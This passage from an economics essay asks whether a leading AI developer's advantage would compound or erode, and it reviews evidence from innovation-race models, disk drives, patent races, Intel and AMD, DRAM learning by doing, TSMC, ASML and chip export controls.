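Both positions can be right, depending on how far apart the firms are. Firms that are nearly level have a lot to gain by getting in front, while a firm far behind may see little point in trying. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) built a model around this idea in *Competition and Innovation* and compared its predictions with data on 311 London-listed firms in seventeen industries from 1973 to 1994.

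In the model, two firms are either level or one step apart. When they are level, fierce competition leaves them with little profit, so each wants to escape by innovating. When one is ahead, fierce competition reduces what the other could earn by catching up, so the follower tries less hard. The follower can also copy the leader without doing any research. If *h* is the rate of free copying, *π* is the leader's profit and *Δ* is the share of that profit a level firm gains by moving ahead, the rates at which firms innovate through their own research are

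$$n_{\text{level}} = \sqrt{h^2 + 2\Delta\pi} - h$$

$$n_{\text{follower}} = \sqrt{h^2 + n_{\text{level}}^2 + 2\pi} - (h + n_{\text{level}})$$

*Δ* ranges from one half, when level firms collude fully, to one, when they compete away all their profits. If the leader's profit is 0.5 and there is no free copying, moving from full collusion to full competition raises the innovation rate of level firms from 0.71 to 1.00 and lowers the follower's from 0.52 to 0.41.

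If competition stays at its fiercest but the follower can also copy for free at a rate of 0.5, its own research rate falls from 0.41 without copying to 0.16. Research and copying together still bring it level at a rate of 0.66, so a lead lasts 1.5 periods on average instead of 2.4. Because a follower can do much less research and still catch up sooner, low research spending by trailing firms is weak evidence that a lead will last.

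In the British data, Aghion and colleagues measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. At any given level of competition, industries whose firms were closer in productivity innovated more. The pattern held when the economists tested whether competition was causing it, using privatisations, the European single market and rulings by Britain's competition authority, all of which changed competition for reasons that had little to do with innovation.

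More competitive industries also had wider productivity gaps between the best firm and the rest. Competition can evidently widen a leader's advantage as well as narrow it, so a crowded market may not keep AI companies close together.

However, the model assumes that leads erode, so it can't show that they do. If a leader gets two steps ahead, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology and is one step behind again. The leader gains nothing by moving further ahead, so it does no research, which is a poor description of the leading AI companies.

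The conditional view is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows how large a gap must be before a close race becomes something near a monopoly. A company six months behind might be nearly level if it can make up the difference with one good idea, or have no hope of catching up if the leader will have automated its research by then.

### Where the two positions part

Five disagreements separate the people who expect an AI lead to compound from those who expect it to erode:

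- How hard followers try. If a lead compounds, trailing companies should cut their efforts or quit as the gap grows. If it erodes, they should try at least as hard as the leader, because they have less to lose by making today's products obsolete.

- How much carries over from one generation to the next. A winner may bring knowledge, money and better research tools into the following round, or a new method may make its experience worthless.

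- What coming first is worth. Followers have reason to give up if the first company takes nearly everything, but a close second that still earns a good living can pay for another attempt.

- How fast rivals copy. The leak rate, meaning the speed at which a follower closes the gap by learning from the leader, has to be set against the leader's own pace. Automation could raise both.

- How strong the feedback is. According to Amadori and colleagues, the dominance doctrine assumes that once AI can do the research, its ability at that work alone will determine the pace of progress. If chips, experiments or scarce ideas still limit the pace, a small lead in automation is worth less. Cunningham and colleagues have yet to estimate whether the feedback can sustain itself once they count the money that better AI brings in. Strong feedback might not produce a single winner either. *Recursive Criticality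 of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an illustrative scenario in which none of three developers could sustain an acceleration alone, but each one's improvements leak out and make the others' research more productive.

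## Do trailing firms try harder or give up? Disk drives, processors and patent races

Few economists have checked whether real companies ease off or try harder when they fall behind. Several of them studied makers of hard disk drives, which store data on spinning magnetic disks. Engineers compare drives by areal density, the number of bits that fit on a square inch of disk, so researchers can easily see who is ahead. Density also rose quickly, which gave them many rounds of competition to study. Lee (2010), in *Strategic Knowledge Disclosure*, puts growth at 30% a year until 1991, 60% a year from 1992 to 1997, and 125% in 1998.

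### Just behind the leader

*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) examined whether a disk drive maker's place in the race helped explain its decision to innovate. Firms behind the leader innovated more, as Jennifer Reinganum's models predict. Trailing firms might have had more easy improvements left to make, or more money to spend, so Lerner controlled for technological opportunity and financing constraints, as well as firm turnover. The pattern was weaker when firms made drives for their own use and when there were many entrants, and Lerner suggests that rivals' moves may matter less in those conditions.

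*Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites two other studies, one by Khanna and one by Czarnitzki and Kraft, as evidence that trailing firms try to catch up. But *An empirical study of technological leadership and persistence in product innovation* (Fontana, Moriniello and Vezzulli, 2015) describes Khanna's result, which comes from high-end mainframe computers, as evidence that designers race when they compete at the frontier. On that reading, Khanna's study is more about close rivals than about laggards.

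How far behind a firm is also matters in disk drives. Carroll, McKendrick and colleagues, in *Differentiation, Variation and Selection*, followed the density of drives from manufacturers around the world between 1965 and 1998 and found that each year's leaders were less likely to advance the next year than the firms right behind them. This looks like leapfrogging, but it doesn't mean that firms try harder the further they fall behind. The distant laggards went out of business more slowly than race theories predict for a winner-take-all contest.

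Carroll and his co-authors had little success explaining the laggards' survival by the usual differences in strategy. A simple random process, in which each firm's density grows by a random percentage each year, fitted the history better. For example, if firms start with equal densities and each improves by either 10% or 50% a year on the toss of a coin, the luckiest firm's density can be 1.4 times the unluckiest's after one year and 3.5 times after four. A firm that is ahead builds on a higher base, but it has the same chance of a large percentage gain as any other firm. Carroll, Harrison and McKendrick (2012) later showed in *Selection and variation in organizational evolution* that the differences between drive makers did widen over time. Because luck alone can produce a growing gap between the best firm and the worst, such a gap is weak evidence that leading makes a firm better at research.

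Release schedules alone can also produce leapfrogging. If two firms each release a new drive every two years, one in odd years and the other in even years, the follower passes the leader every year, even if both spend the same amount on research. AI companies similarly swap places at the top of benchmark tables, and some of those changes may mainly reflect whose model is newest.

### Old leaders and smaller drives

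Disk drives also shrank, from disks 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and finally 2.5 inches, and each size was a new generation of the technology. To make the next size, a firm had to find a workable arrangement of components by trial and error, build new assembly lines and learn to produce in volume.

Established disk drive makers were bad at moving to the next size of drive. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to explain why, using records of drive makers from 1981 to 1998. A 2013 draft of the paper describes the full data set, which covers 178 firms over 23 years and comes from an annual trade publication. Only about half of the major incumbents ever moved to the next size, and they did so about two years later than the newcomers. The others gradually disappeared as demand for their old drives shrank.

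Igami considered three forces. The replacement effect gives an incumbent a reason to wait, the threat of new competitors gives it a reason to hurry, and moving to 3.5-inch drives may cost it more or less than it costs a newcomer. To separate these forces, Igami first estimated how readily buyers switched between 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch drives, then how much profit a firm would earn with any given number of competitors, and finally the innovation costs that best explained what firms did. Igami could then use the model to rerun the industry's history with firms ignoring one of the forces and see how much changed.

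Protecting old products explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and newcomers. The other two forces pushed incumbents to innovate, since they had strong reasons to get in before their rivals and could do so at a lower cost than newcomers. So bureaucracy may explain less of the delay at big, old firms than people had thought.

The 57% figure depends on the model being roughly right about what firms expected and what innovation cost them. It is also a finding about bringing products to market. Drive makers, including the incumbents who moved late, agreed on which sizes were coming, and Igami takes that shared plan as given.

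Leaders did better within a product generation. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* models a race across several product generations. In the model, small firms bring their own inventions to market when they pioneer a new generation or improve a young one. In a mature generation they license their inventions instead, and the existing leaders stay on top. The paper's tests on disk drives from 1977 to 1997 support the model. *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (2010), a history of the business, describes a similar pattern. The most successful firms worked aggressively on the new components their biggest customers needed, and in doing so ignored one emerging market after another.

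A leader may gain from being copied. Lee studied disk drive makers from 1987 to 1999 and found that when leading firms disclosed knowledge about their core technologies, laggards became more likely to imitate them. The leaders then released their next generation sooner, and the laggards released theirs later. Lee argues that imitation kept the laggards busy with the leader's current technology when they could have been looking for a replacement. But a leader with a new generation nearly ready may also have more to disclose, which would produce some of the same pattern. If Lee is right, copying can shorten a leader's time lead while making the follower less likely ever to overtake it.

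### Patent winners stay close to what they won

Evidence from patents is more favourable to leaders. Patent races are hard to study because the loser usually ends up without a patent. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, used US patent office records to identify both winners and losers. An application normally stays secret for 18 months, so two firms can apply to patent the same invention without knowing about each other. The examiner then rejects the overlapping claims in the later application and cites the earlier one as the reason. Thompson and Kuhn found these pairs by running text-recognition software on 4.2 million documents from examiners.

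In April 2005, Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent on ways of identifying cardiac events. Pacesetter filed an overlapping application eight months later. Both companies eventually got a patent, but the examiner refused some of what Pacesetter had asked for. Races like this were common. They involved 10–11% of all patents, ranging from 4.9% in biotechnology to 15.7% in computing.

Firms that win patent races may be better at research to begin with, so a simple comparison of winners and losers could exaggerate the value of winning. Thompson and Kuhn therefore looked only at pairs of patent applications filed within six months of each other, when something as minor as a lawyer's illness could decide who filed first. The winning and losing firms had similar revenue, assets and staff numbers. Even so, the winners were 11% more likely to do follow-on research and did 14% more of it. The winners'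 later work also stayed closer to the original patent, while the losers tended to move into neighbouring areas.

Thompson and Kuhn measured follow-on research by how often a firm's later patents cited its own patent from the race. Citations are an imperfect measure of research, but each firm already knew about its own patent, so a difference in awareness can't explain the result. The true effect may be larger than 14%, because the comparison leaves out losers who abandoned their applications. About a third of losers did so, compared with 12% of winners. The other two-thirds of losers still got a patent, though a narrower one, whereas most of the theory assumes an all-or-nothing prize.

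The extra 14% after every win doesn't seem to have added up to lasting dominance for whole companies. Winning a race made no measurable difference to a firm's total research spending or profit. The 100 firms with the most patents in the sample generally won about half of their close races, and their records varied slightly less than they would have if coin tosses had decided the winners. If each win had made the next one much more likely, some firms would have built up long winning records.

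However, this method can't detect a race that ended early. It misses any firm that quit before filing because it saw a rival pulling ahead, and any company so dominant that nobody came within six months of it. Thompson and Kuhn therefore can't show how many followers give up, though they do show that many keep going almost to the end, contrary to the models in which a tiny lead decides the race.

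Fontana and his co-authors studied products and also found that leaders kept innovating. They collected data on 1,818 hubs, routers and switches that 265 firms sold between 1990 and 1999. This equipment connects computers in an office. To decide who was ahead, they estimated how much each technical feature added to a product's price and then measured how far each firm was from the best available product. The closer a firm was to the best, the more likely it was to bring out another product in the next period. Leaders in one kind of equipment also tended to innovate in a related kind.

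That is nearly the reverse of what happened in disk drives. Part of the reason may be that a new product doesn't have to be an advance. A leading firm can release several versions of a good router for different customers, and each one counts as a new product. But a drive maker that wants to raise the density of its drives has to beat its own previous best.

### Intel with and without AMD

Intel and its smaller rival AMD together sold 95% of the processors in personal computers in the 1990s and early 2000s. AMD tried harder relative to its size, spending 20% of its revenue on research from 1993 to 2004 while Intel spent 11%, but its research budget was only about a quarter as large in dollars. Even so, AMD's K6 chip narrowed Intel's lead in 1997, and its Athlon brought the two companies level in mid-2000. Customers were slower to switch, and AMD's market share never rose above 22% while it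 had the faster product.

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD spur Intel to innovate more?*, built a model of the contest to estimate what would have happened if AMD had never existed. Each quarter, a firm either improves its chip by 20% or fails to improve it at all. The chance of success is

$$P = \frac{a\,x}{1 + a\,x}$$

where *x* is the firm's research spending that quarter, in millions of dollars, and *a* is how productive that spending is. For Intel at the frontier, *a* is about 0.001, so $1 billion buys a 50% chance. A firm that is *k* steps behind gets a bonus, because it can learn from what the leader has already done. Its *a* is 3.94√*k* times as high. If Intel were one step behind, it would need only about $250 million for the same 50% chance, and four steps behind it would need about $130 million.

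Goettler and Gordon fitted the model to the industry's actual prices, market shares, spending and rates of improvement, then removed AMD from it. Innovation was 4.2% faster with Intel alone. The chance that the best available chip would improve in a given quarter rose from about 60% to 62%, and total research spending roughly doubled, from $830 million to nearly $1.7 billion a quarter. Consumers were still $12 billion a year worse off because prices were higher.

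Processors don't wear out, so even a monopolist has to compete with the chips it sold three years ago. It would spend more on research because it has to offer something much better to persuade people to upgrade, and it can charge a high price when they do. Goettler and Gordon point out that the result could reverse in a market growing so fast that most buyers were new. AI companies mostly charge by the month or by the amount of use, and their market is growing quickly, so the 4.2% is a poor guide to what would happen if one of them lost its main rival. In Igami's draft, a simulated ban on foreign disk drives slowed innovation in that industry, which is another reason for caution.

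A more useful result for AI comes from varying how much the follower can learn from the leader. Goettler and Gordon simulated two identical firms, each with Intel's strengths. With learning at the estimated level, the firms took turns in the lead and were usually level or one step apart. With no learning, they competed hard until one fell seven steps behind, when the leader's chips were about 3.6 times as fast as the follower's. The follower then stopped trying, and the leader slowed down too because it no longer had a serious rival.

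In the same model, the follower can keep coming back or give up for good, depending on how much it can learn from the leader. Learning also makes a lead less valuable. Being ahead was worth over $300 billion more than being behind when firms couldn't learn from each other, but $75 billion more when they could, because the loser of one round then had a good chance of winning a later one. The two firms innovated fastest when learning was at about 40% of the estimated level, which was enough to keep the follower in the race while still giving the leader a lead worth defending.

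A firm that has fallen far behind may try a riskier approach instead of giving up. In Andrews (2016), *Two Ways to the Top*, the follower can choose between a standard line of research, which costs more the further behind the firm is, and a "crazy" one, which is less likely to work but costs the same regardless of the gap. It switches to the crazy one once the gap is large enough. A trailing AI company might likewise stop trying to match the leader's models and bet on a different method. An observer who tracked only how well the company copied the leader could mistake this for quitting.

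### What each study counted

Several of these results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted different things.

| Study | What counted as innovation | Who did more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lerner | Innovation in disk drives | Firms behind the leader |
| Carroll and colleagues | A higher storage density the next year | Firms just behind the leaders |
| Igami | A move to the next size of drive | Newcomers |
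| Thompson and Kuhn | Later patents that built on the one in the race | Winners |
| Fontana and colleagues | Any new networking product | Leaders |

A firm can keep improving the technology it won with and still lose the next generation to a newcomer. The patent winners did more research close to what they had patented, and the leading drive makers kept working on components for their existing customers. Leaders will therefore tend to look ahead of their challengers in studies that count follow-on work, but behind them in studies that count moves to a new generation.

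Drive makers with poor storage density survived longer than expected, but firms that never moved to a smaller drive size gradually disappeared. Lee cites a count by Clayton Christensen and colleagues, which found that of the 124 firms that entered the industry between 1976 and 1990, 100 had failed, left or been bought by the end. It seems that a firm could trail within a generation of drives for years, but that missing a generation was much more dangerous.

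Whether trailing firms try harder or give up seems to depend on how far behind they are. Firms slightly behind usually keep trying, and in disk drives they often tried harder than the leader. The evidence that distant followers give up comes mainly from models, partly because firms that quit early are hard to find in the data.

### A disk drive does not design its successor

Better AI can speed up an AI company's research, whereas better disk drives didn't make a drive maker's engineers work faster. In Goettler and Gordon's equation, only the follower gets a bonus to its research productivity, so the leader would need one too to represent automated research. If the leader's AI made each dollar of its research 3.9 times as productive as the follower's, that would cancel out the follower's advantage from being one step behind. The race could then look more like the version without learning,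 in which the follower eventually quits. The 3.9 comes from two chip makers that licensed each other's technology extensively, so the figure for AI companies could be very different.

Igami's results are also less reassuring for trailing AI firms than they first appear. Established drive makers had lower innovation costs than newcomers and strong reasons to move first, but profit from their old products held them back more than anything else. That deterrent seems weak for automated research, and without it the remaining forces in Igami's model favour the incumbent. Those forces may still not put the incumbent ahead, since up to 43% of the innovation gap between incumbents and newcomers could have causes other than old-product profits.

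Lerner found that trailing firms' extra effort was less pronounced for drives made for internal use. That exception may also matter for AI, because a company's automated researchers are an internal product, at least at first. The comparison is loose, because a computer maker that built its own drives was partly sheltered from competition with other drive makers, whereas an AI company automates its research largely to compete.

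A drive maker could also buy a rival's product and measure its density. An AI company can test a rival's public models but not the ones still in internal use, so it may not know how far behind it is. Companies can misjudge this badly. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark* describes an experiment with roughly 3,000 Italian firms, which on average underestimated the share of their competitors using AI or robotics by about 25 percentage points. Firms that were told the true figures planned to adopt more robotics but hardly changed their plans for AI, possibly because about half the firms in the experiment already planned to use AI by 2027, or because its returns were still uncertain. A frontier developer watches its rivals much more closely than these firms, which were buying technology, but it can also misjudge a gap and might keep spending in a race it has already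 lost or give up one it could still win.

The disk drive evidence doesn't show which kind of change automated research would be. If it mainly speeds up work on today's methods, it resembles progress within a mature generation of drives, where the leaders kept their lead. If it makes radically different methods easy to try, it could be more like the arrival of a smaller disk, and a company with little invested in the current approach might develop the new methods first.

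## Does leadership carry over from one chip generation to the next?

Disk drive makers that missed a generation often failed, but the history of disk drives doesn't explain why some firms reach a new generation better prepared than others. Chip makers improve with practice, and economists have measured how much of that practice helps them make the next generation of chips.

A chip factory builds hundreds of chips at a time on a disc of silicon, and a speck of dust can ruin any of them. Engineers call the share that works the yield. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that up to 90% of a new chip's output can be faulty at first, and that the failure rate can fall below 10% with experience. Processing a disc costs about the same however many of its chips work, so raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip to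 about a ninth. Economists call it learning by doing when a firm's unit costs fall as its cumulative output (everything it has made so far) rises.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning to engineers' deliberate work to raise yields, not to production volume alone. Some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only to the site where they developed it, so a company loses part of that knowledge when it moves the process to another factory.

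In the 1980s many Americans worried that Japan would take over the chip industry through learning by doing. Memory chips were thought to be "technology drivers", meaning that what a firm learned by making them would lower the cost of everything it made afterwards. If so, a brief subsidy that put Japanese firms ahead in one generation of memory chips could keep them ahead in all the later ones. People who expect an early AI lead to compound make much the same argument.

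### What memory makers learned, and from whom

Irwin and Klenow tested that fear on DRAM, the memory that holds a computer's data while it runs. They had quarterly sales figures from 1974 to 1992 for 32 companies and seven generations of chip, from the 4K (about four thousand bits) to the 16M (about sixteen million). They had no cost data, so they inferred each company's costs from prices and market shares, taking into account that a company may sell cheaply at first to gain experience.

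On average, each doubling of experience cut costs by about 20%. A firm's experience included all of its own past output and roughly 30% of everyone else's:

$$\text{cost} \propto E^{-0.32}, \qquad E = Q_{\text{own}} + 0.3\,Q_{\text{others}}$$

Each *Q* is the number of chips of that generation made to date. Suppose the industry has made 100 million chips, of which the leader made 40 million and a follower 10 million. If no knowledge leaked between firms, the follower's costs would be 56% higher than the leader's. With spillovers at the measured rate, they would be only 15% higher.

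A firm learned more than three times as much from making an extra chip itself as from a rival making one. But rivals' combined output was usually more than three times the firm's own, so in total a typical firm learned more from the rest of the industry than from its own factories.

Firms learned as easily from foreign firms as from firms in their own country. Japanese companies learned no faster than others, although earlier researchers had estimated that yields on 16K chips reached 39% in Japan by 1982, compared with 26% in America. Irwin and Klenow couldn't tell how the knowledge spread. Engineers may have taken it to new jobs, or firms may have shared it in joint ventures.

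This practice made a real difference to the next generation of chips in only two of the seven cases Irwin and Klenow tested. Each 4K chip a company made added about a third as much to its experience with 16K chips as each 16K chip did, and each 256K chip added about an eighth as much to its experience with 1M chips as each 1M chip did. In the other cases the effect was zero, tiny or too uncertain to rely on. Newcomers did well as a result. Seven companies entered the market with the 64K chip while five left, and four entered with the 256K chip while three left. Each generation lasted three to five years, so Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gain from subsidising one would probably be short-lived.

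That counts against lock-in, but only lock-in from practice on the production line. Irwin and Klenow gave each firm its own starting level of cost, which could reflect earlier research or better engineers. Such an advantage could last for decades without showing up as carry-over. Four of the 32 companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Texas Instruments) sold all seven generations, so some firms evidently had a lasting advantage. The estimates for single generations are also shaky. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady change in costs over time, the average learning rate barely moved, but the rate for 1M chips fell from 18% to 1%.

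Newer data show more carry-over. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) studies foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, from 2004 to 2019. It estimates a learning rate of about 22% and large spillovers across borders, much as in memory chips. But it also finds that experience with one technology lowers a manufacturer's costs on others. The data identify only the country each factory is in, so the paper treats each country as a single company. Some of this carry-over could therefore be knowledge passing between, say, two Taiwanese firms.

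An AI company can reuse much of its code, training data and tests from one model to the next, so it is more like a modern foundry than a 1980s memory-chip maker.

### Memory changes hands

American firms, including Intel, built the DRAM business in the early 1970s. By the mid-1980s Japanese firms sold most of the world's DRAM, and Intel left the business in 1985. South Korea's Samsung developed its first 64K chip in 1983, roughly four years after its American and Japanese rivals. Three generations later, with the 4M chip in 1988, it was about six months behind, and by the early 1990s it sold more DRAM than any other company.

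Samsung had a lot of help. Goldberg and colleagues cite a count of 22 technology alliances that Samsung and two other Korean conglomerates formed with foreign companies, mostly American, between 1983 and 1985. The Korean government paid for most of the country's chip research through the 1980s. Japanese firms shared much less with Korean firms because they expected them to become competitors. American trade policy may have helped too. Under a 1986 agreement with the United States, Japan's government pressed its chip makers to produce less, which left a gap that Korean firms were free to fill. Irwin and Klenow estimate that this pressure held back Japanese firms' 64K and 256K chips as much as a 25% rise in costs would have.

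Irwin and Klenow's data end in 1992, about when Samsung became the largest DRAM maker, a position it then held for about three decades. So leadership did carry over once it reached Korea, probably because new factories had become so expensive. Samsung kept building them during slumps, when weaker competitors cut back or left. The last big Japanese DRAM maker, Elpida, filed for bankruptcy in 2012. By the third quarter of 2026, Samsung, its Korean rival SK hynix and the American firm Micron together had 87% of the market (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*).

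SK hynix briefly took first place from Samsung in 2025 with the help of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside an AI processor. SK hynix was a key supplier of two HBM generations to Nvidia, the largest maker of AI processors. A second article by the same reporter, 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, gives estimates of each firm's share of HBM revenue from the market research firm Counterpoint:

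| Quarter | SK hynix | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 64% | 15% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 58% | 21% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 50% | 33% |

After that last quarter, SK hynix told investors that its strengths, including its yields and its customers' trust, "cannot be replicated in a short period of time" (Jie 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). Three months later, the investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung had already overtaken it, with third-quarter HBM revenue of $8.7 billion to SK hynix's $7.6 billion (권 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The estimate is rough because Bernstein worked from regional export figures. In November, a Counterpoint analyst still predicted that Samsung would retake first place in 2027 (quoted in 박 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*).

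Samsung caught up by taking a risk with the new generation, HBM4. It used its latest DRAM process, while its rivals at first kept the one from the previous generation. New processes normally start with poor yields, so keeping the old process, as SK hynix did, looked safer. But SK hynix then had trouble with the timing of HBM4's data signals, which delayed approval by customers. Its share also fell partly because it moved some factory capacity to ordinary DRAM, which was selling at record prices.

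Samsung was already the largest DRAM maker and had its own foundry to make the chip at the base of each stack. The episode shows that a rich follower with closely related skills can turn a leader's 49-point lead in market share into a near tie in little more than a year, but a small company might not have been able to afford the gamble.

### How Intel lost the lead in manufacturing

Intel lost its lead in processor manufacturing more slowly, going from about three years ahead of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry company, to about a year behind in two generations. Intel's first chips with three-dimensional transistors, which leak less current, went on sale in 2012, about three years before TSMC had its own in volume production. Intel planned its 10-nanometre process for around 2016 but didn't reach large volumes until 2019. TSMC had its equivalent, which it called 7-nanometre, in volume production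 in 2018. The names are marketing labels, and the two processes packed in transistors about equally densely.

Goldberg and colleagues cite Intel's 14- and 10-nanometre processes as examples of learning by doing that kept the company ahead. The 10-nanometre process seems a poor example, since it caused Intel to lose its lead. Intel had more practice than anyone at making advanced processors, but it tried to shrink too many features at once, and its experience didn't help enough with the new problems.

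TSMC moved in smaller steps and gained practice from enormous orders for phone chips. In 2019 it began volume production with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print finer patterns. Intel had put more money into developing that technology than any other chip maker, yet it didn't sell a processor made with it until late 2023. TSMC's customers included AMD, which used TSMC's better factories to compete with Intel.

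An AI company could lose its lead in the same way, even with the most computing power and the most experienced staff, if it spent two years on an approach that doesn't work while a more cautious rival kept improving. Automated research might help the leader notice the mistake sooner, but it could also let the company do more work on the wrong approach before anyone stops it.

### The leads that have lasted

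TSMC has kept the manufacturing lead since it passed Intel, and its lead in sales has grown. In the second quarter of 2026, its share of the foundry business reached a record 72.5%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its revenue for the quarter was nearly $40.2 billion, including the first sales from its new 2-nanometre process, according to 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026). Samsung's foundry business came second with $3.26 billion.

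At that scale, the leader can pay for the next generation much more easily than anyone else. Bown and Wang (2024) estimate that a new chip factory costs around $20 billion, which is half of TSMC's quarterly revenue but a year and a half of revenue for Samsung's foundry. Samsung can also draw on its memory profits, but TSMC can spread its costs over many more chips. Goldberg and colleagues point out that foundries pool orders from many customers, so TSMC gains experience from all of them.

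Switching foundries is also expensive, because a customer usually has to redesign its chip to suit the new factory. In 2022, about six months before TSMC, Samsung announced the first production of 3-nanometre chips, which used a new type of transistor. It had trouble with yields, and most large customers stayed with their existing foundries. Moving early to a newer process helped Samsung in HBM but brought it few foundry customers.

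ASML, a Dutch company, has an even stronger position because it is the only firm that sells EUV lithography machines. Each machine makes its light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, then directs that light with some of the smoothest mirrors ever made. ASML worked on the technology for about two decades before chip makers could use it for mass production. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, had dominated lithography in the 1980s and much of the 1990s, but neither brought an EUV machine to market.

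A competitor would have to replace ASML's suppliers as well as its designs. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf make the mirrors and the lasers, and ASML bought the American maker of its light sources in 2013. The engineers who assemble and repair the machines also know much that they couldn't easily write down. ASML's biggest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, helped pay to develop the machines, so they had little reason to fund a second supplier.

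Nvidia's advantage comes partly from software. Since 2007 it has offered CUDA, a set of tools for running general calculations on its graphics chips, and researchers built most early AI software on it. A buyer that switches to a rival's chip has to rewrite and retest its programs, even if the new chip is rated just as fast. The largest buyers can afford to do this. Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. AI that writes code should also make it easier to move programs from one chip to another, so automated research could weaken Nvidia's lead.

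AI developers have only some of these protections. Training costs favour large companies, as factory costs do in chips, but customers can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. Know-how that exists only in employees' heads protects a leading company until those employees leave. If AI systems took over the research, a company would depend less on keeping its staff, but more of its know-how would be in files that somebody could steal.

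### China's lag and the export controls

China has tried to build an advanced chip industry for decades. In the period Goldberg and colleagues examined, it subsidised the industry about as heavily as other countries did, relative to the size of its market. Yet it had not reached the frontier in any part of the supply chain. They found no country other than the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were American allies and could get it. China had less to bargain with, because until the 2010s its chip market was too small for it to persuade foreign firms to share their methods.

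Companies can enter the market for older chip technology more easily. *Industrial Policy in Chips* (Goldberg, 2025), a set of slides on the same research, compares the prices of Taiwanese and Chinese wafers (the discs of silicon that chips are made on) for 90-nanometre chips and concludes that second movers can enter at a low price when knowledge crosses borders. The sales figures fit this. SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, just behind Samsung's 5.9% (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026). But its growth came largely from a memory shortage, demand for supporting chips for AI servers, and customers stocking up on PC parts, so it doesn't show that SMIC was catching up with TSMC's technology.

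China's CXMT had 9% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when prices were soaring. Its share was up from 5% a year earlier but down from 10% the quarter before. Counterpoint expects it could fall further as the Korean firms sell more HBM4.

At the frontier, the time gap seems to persist. SMIC's 7-nanometre process first appeared in a Huawei phone in August 2023, about five years after phones with TSMC's equivalent went on sale. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found an improved SMIC process in another Huawei phone, but it was still less dense than the 5-nanometre process TSMC introduced in 2020.

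Export controls are probably part of the reason China lags. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of many advanced chips and the equipment to make them. SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which raises costs and lowers yields. But China was well behind before 2022, so the controls can't explain the whole gap. They also push Chinese chip makers to buy Chinese equipment, which gives local suppliers the practice they lacked. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, though it had not yet produced working chips.

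Governments can stop an EUV machine at a border because it is the size of a bus and only one company makes it. It would be much harder to stop a training method that a few people can remember. The lag in chips therefore suggests that hardware controls could preserve an AI leader's advantage in computing power, but it is weak evidence of how long the leader could keep its algorithms secret.

### Chips that design chips

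The chip industry has already automated a large part of its own research. In the early 1970s engineers drew circuits largely by hand. Today they describe what a chip should do in a programming language, and software turns that description into a layout of billions of transistors and simulates the result before anyone pays for a factory run. That software runs on the previous generation of chips, so better chips help engineers design better ones.

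From the 1980s, specialist vendors sold chip design software to anyone who would pay, and the gains spread across the industry. In principle, a company with the best chips and the best design software could have pulled away by keeping both to itself, and large firms such as IBM and Intel did write many of their own tools. But a start-up could buy the same tools as an established firm and send its design to TSMC for manufacturing. Goldberg and colleagues report that companies without factories now make up roughly 90% of chip firms and earn about a third of the industry's revenue.

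The vendors of chip design software have been much harder to displace than their customers. Goldberg and colleagues cite an estimate that three vendors, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics (now part of Siemens), control about 85% of the market. Vendors work with foundries on each new process before it is ready, and chip designers spend years learning their software.

It also did not set off runaway progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the paper, reports that the industry's research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, chip makers must double their research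 effort about every ten years to maintain the same pace.

That decline happened even though researchers had steadily better computers and software, so automation helped too little to offset the growing difficulty of the work. But people still did much of the research, and a better chip saved only some of their time.

Rising research costs slow the leader down, but they also reduce the number of competitors. More than twenty companies could make the most advanced processors and similar chips in the early 2000s, but by 2020 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still trying to. If AI progress becomes more expensive in the same way, the number of companies at the frontier could fall even if knowledge keeps leaking to followers, because a follower that knows how to build the next model may not be able to afford it.

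### Will AI companies sell their tools?

AI companies already sell some of the tools they use for research, such as coding agents. But they have a reason to hold back their best research systems, because selling one to another AI developer would speed up a rival. Vendors of chip design software don't have this problem. Synopsys, for example, doesn't make chips, so it can sell to any chip company without helping a competitor.

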